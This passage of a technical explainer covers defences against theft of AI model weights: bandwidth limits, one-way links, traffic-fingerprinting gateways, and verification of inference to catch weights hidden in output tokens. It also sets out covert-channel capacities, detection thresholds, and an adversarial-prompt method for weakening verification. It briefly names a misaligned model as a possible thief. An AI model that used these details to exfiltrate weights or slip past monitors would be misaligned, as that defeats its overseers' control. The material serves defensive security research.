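Diodes are also easier to use at the boundary than inside the cluster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) consider letting data flow only one way between groups of AI chips, and expect this would require custom networking equipment.

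A reachability tool can represent a diode as a one-way edge. The rules for chains of connections assume that data can flow both ways once a connection is open, so the operator has to exempt the diode from that assumption. Otherwise, the tool will wrongly report a path out through it.

### Bandwidth limits

A bandwidth limit restricts how fast data can leave the cluster. Ryan Greenblatt proposed using one to protect model weights in Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*. Greenblatt estimated about a 60% chance that upload limits and compressed outputs would be a useful line of defence, even without strong guarantees.

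The time a theft takes is the size of the file in bits divided by the speed of the link. A terabyte is 8 × 10¹² bits:

| Outbound limit | Time for 1 terabyte | Time if the thief compresses it 16-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 8 minutes |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 14 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 6 days |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 58 days |

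The last column uses Brown and Mazeika's estimate, in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*, that attackers could shrink a model up to 16-fold with minimal trade-offs. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compression makes theft easier. A model already stored in compact form would presumably shrink less.

A bandwidth limit has to be physical to hold despite a configuration error. Someone can misconfigure a software rate limit on a 100-gigabit switch port, but no setting can push a link past one megabit a second if that is the most its hardware can carry. The operator also has to add up the capacity of all the links, since ten of these can carry ten megabits a second.

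Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* announced preliminary controls on outbound bandwidth in May 2025. The controls make unusual traffic easier to spot, so that security systems can block it before the model weights are stolen.

An operator can't set an inference cluster's limit below the traffic its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* estimates that OpenAI produces roughly a terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is about the same size. At a terabyte a day, or 93 megabits a second, a thief who took over the whole link could copy out the model in a day. One commenter objected that customers would notice a day without answers. A thief who wants to stay hidden can use only the spare capacity that the operator keeps for busy periods.

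Compressing the answers before they cross the boundary allows a lower limit. A language model predicts each next word, so arithmetic coding can use very few bits for words the model rates as likely. A computer outside the cluster with the same model then decompresses the text. On real chatbot conversations, this reduced the text to 18% of its original size, or 9% with models adapted to the topic. At 9%, the limit could fall to about 8 megabits a second. Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take 11 days, but only 17 hours if the thief first compressed them 16-fold.

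In a more extreme scheme, a weak model outside the boundary generates ten yes-or-no questions and a strong model inside answers them, so each task needs only ten bits of outbound data. The questions don't have to cross the boundary, because the strong model's side can work out what they will be. The scheme isn't reliable enough for production. On harder tests, it closed only 7–38% of the performance gap between the two models.

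Bandwidth limits don't protect small secrets. A 256-bit encryption key crosses a one-megabit-per-second link in about a quarter of a millisecond. A reachability proof protects the key and the weights equally well, provided that its model of the network is right.

### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart and colleagues use different controls at different boundaries:

| Boundary | Main requirement | What can still cross |
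|---|---|---|
| Between the SL5 Network and the outside | No network connection | Whatever people carry |
| Between two sites of the SL5 Network | At least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers | Ordinary internal traffic, encrypted |
| Between a Weight Enclave and the rest of the SL5 Network | A hardware limit on outbound data | Code going in, and requests and small outputs |
| Between two Weight Enclaves | No direct network link | Large transfers on encrypted physical media |

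Using two suppliers keeps a flaw in one company's encryptor from exposing the traffic. Each encryptor's cryptographic hardware must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Enclave traffic that leaves the secure area must run through hardened conduits or alarmed carriers, even when encrypted.

The hardware limit is meant to work even if nobody detects the theft. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that it works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. They suggest keeping those outputs small, for example by removing the model's written reasoning or by sending out only experiment plans for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. Their draft doesn't yet give a figure for the limit, which depends on the model's size and on how long the operator wants a theft to take.

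It also leaves open how to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance link can be secure against the most capable states, even with several encryptors. If none can, the sites would have to exchange large amounts of data by courier.

A van that takes ten hours to deliver 1,000 terabytes of drives averages 222 gigabits a second, so data rate isn't necessarily the obstacle to training across sites. The delay is a bigger problem, because training normally combines results from all the machines after every step, often within seconds. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could instead train by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) and exchange updates once a day on physical media, and they ask for other ideas.

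Couriers also create an egress path that no reachability tool models. The list of permitted exits has to include the drives, with a record of who encrypted them, who carried them and where they went.

### Recording everything that crosses the wires

Limits and diodes don't show an auditor what went through a permitted exit. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose a gateway device that would record a hash of all data entering and leaving a data centre. They designed it for future international agreements on AI, under which an operator might have to show a distrustful foreign inspector that it ran only the work it declared.

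The gateway would normally sit just inside the point where the data centre removes the internet's encryption, so that it handles readable data. For outbound traffic, the process works like this:

1. The operator's device and the auditor's device each commit to a random number before either reveals it. The gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
2. The gateway uses these numbers to overwrite header fields that a sender could otherwise use for hidden messages. The choice of source port alone could carry about 15 bits per connection. A table of the changes ensures that replies still reach the right program.
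3. The gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
4. A processor computes a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends only the hash to the auditor.
5. The operator stores the full contents.
6. Later, the auditor picks a hash and demands the contents behind it. The operator sends them to a separate secure facility, which reruns the model on the same prompts and checks that the output produces the same hash.

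The auditor learns whether the hashes match without reading the contents. Neither side has to trust the other's processors, because splitters on the fibre carrying the hashes divert part of the light to a second fibre, so each side gets a copy. The operator can use its copy to check that the auditor receives only hashes. Optical isolators, which let light through in only one direction, keep the operator from interfering with the auditor's line.

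Each hash has to cover enough text that the auditor can't recover the text from the hash. If it covered a single token, the auditor could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in a typical vocabulary and see which one matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest at least ten tokens per hash. A hash that covers too much text is slow to check, and checking a single hash for a month of traffic would take a month of computing.

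For a cluster of 100,000 accelerators, the operator would have to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, a deliberately high estimate that assumes a separate 200-byte message for every token. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which Cankaya and colleagues put at less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their software simulation ran at only 39 megabits a second, although other teams have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits a second.

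Some ways to send hidden data would remain:

| Hidden channel | Estimated capacity | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tokens in model outputs | 40 Mbit/s from 200,000 accelerators | Make reruns match exactly |
| Order of packets from different connections | Potentially very high | Fix the order |
| Number of packets in each 10-millisecond window | About 2 kbit/s | Fix the number for each connection |
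| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kbit a day | Look for unusual failure rates |
| Untapped wires, radio and power lines | No estimate | Physical monitoring |

The last row is the hardest. The design assumes that the gateway is the only way out, and Cankaya and colleagues leave confirming this to physical monitoring, which they don't design. Inspectors would have to trace every cable that leaves the building and make sure nobody adds another.

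Placing taps closer to the accelerators would reduce this dependence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes tamper-evident taps on individual chips, servers or larger groups, which both sides inspect for hidden functions. Data leaving a server would pass through a tap on the server's only network link, even if the data later left the building through an unlisted cable. But a large cluster would need thousands of taps, which would record random samples instead of all traffic.

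Traffic records also come too late to stop a theft. Even a perfect record may not be checked until a month after a thief has sent the weights out. Records are therefore more useful against an operator who fears getting caught than against a foreign spy or a misaligned model.

### Weights hidden in model outputs

The 40-megabit figure comes from research on how much data a compromised inference server could hide in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes limiting this amount by rerunning some of the answers on a trusted server.

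A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then picks one using random numbers generated from a seed. A checker that knows the seed can work out which token the server should have picked. If the server chooses different tokens to encode stolen data, its output will not match the checker's.

Honest servers sometimes disagree with it too, because chips round numbers differently depending on how they group their calculations. When two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change the winner. This happened at about 2% of tokens in Rinberg and colleagues' experiments. The checker has to accept either token at such a point, which leaves a thief some room:

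```
hidden bits in an answer  ≤  sum over its tokens of
                             log₂(number of tokens the checker would accept)
```

A token can carry no hidden data if it is the only acceptable one at its position, and at most one bit if there are two. This limit applies to every way of hiding data in the tokens, including methods not yet discovered. Checking answers takes less compute than generating them, because the server can process all of an answer's tokens in one pass and needs to check only a random sample of answers.

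Rinberg and colleagues tested models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the amount of data a server could hide in its output to less than 0.5% of what an unchecked server could send, or roughly 0.1 bits per token. If the server produced about a terabyte of output a day, stealing a terabyte of weights would take more than 200 days instead of one.

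Cankaya and colleagues' cluster uses the same limit, but a thief could steal the terabyte from it in under three days because it produces 400 million tokens a second. Without checks, the cluster could send out the terabyte in about 20 minutes. A busy service therefore needs a tighter limit per token, or a limit on its total output.

The 200-fold slowdown also assumes ordinary prompts. Kezins (2026), in *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification*, showed that an attacker who chooses the prompts can reduce the slowdown to between 60-fold and 118-fold. Prompts that broke up words and mixed scripts made the model less certain of its next token, so the checker had to accept more alternatives.

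A checker also needs a rule for when to raise the alarm. If it did so for every flagged token, and wrongly flagged one honest token in 10,000, it would raise a false alarm about every 20 answers of 500 tokens. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, instead combine weak evidence from many answers. Their score starts at 1, rises when an answer contains more suspicious tokens than would be expected in honest traffic, and otherwise falls or stays the same. Raising the alarm when the score reaches 200 keeps the chance of any false alarm below 1%, however long the monitor runs, provided the prompts and the serving system stay like those used to calibrate it.

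When the attacker didn't know the seed, the monitor detected every simulated theft, typically within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knew the seed could hide data only in near-ties. Against that attacker, the monitor detected every theft from Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token but none from Qwen3-30B-A3B at 0.030, because that model's answers already contained more mismatches when no data was being stolen.

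Each simulation stopped after 250 answers, a tiny fraction of a large service's traffic, so a longer run might have caught more. But at 0.03 bits per token, a 256-bit key fits into about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Like bandwidth limits, the method therefore protects weights but not small secrets.

The best remedy may be to remove the rounding differences. According to Cankaya and colleagues, inference can already be reproduced exactly under fixed conditions, and DeepSeek has released software that does this for a large production model. If every rerun matched exactly, the checker would need to accept only one token at each point, so the server could not hide anything in its choice of tokens.

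### Finding the links that need protection

All these measures depend on a complete list of the links that cross the boundary, which reachability analysis can help compile. A tool can treat every active switch port without a recorded neighbour as a link to the outside and search for paths to it from the GPU machines. Each path leads to a cable that somebody has to trace, but the search can't reveal a hidden radio device attached to a server. The operator can also use Batfish's check for required devices to confirm that every packet leaving the cluster passes through the recording gateway.

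The tool can look for direct links between enclaves that the SL5 draft forbids. It could also check the bandwidth limit if the snapshot included the speed of each link. Data can leave an enclave no faster than the lowest combined speed of any set of links that separates its machines from everything else. Suppose an enclave has two approved links of one megabit a second each, so stealing a terabyte should take 46 days. If the tool finds a forgotten management link of one gigabit a second, the theft could take a little over two hours.

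Inside the boundary, routes and ACLs still determine which machines can reach the permitted exits. If only the AI gateway can reach the outbound link, a program that takes over a storage server must also break into the gateway to send anything out.
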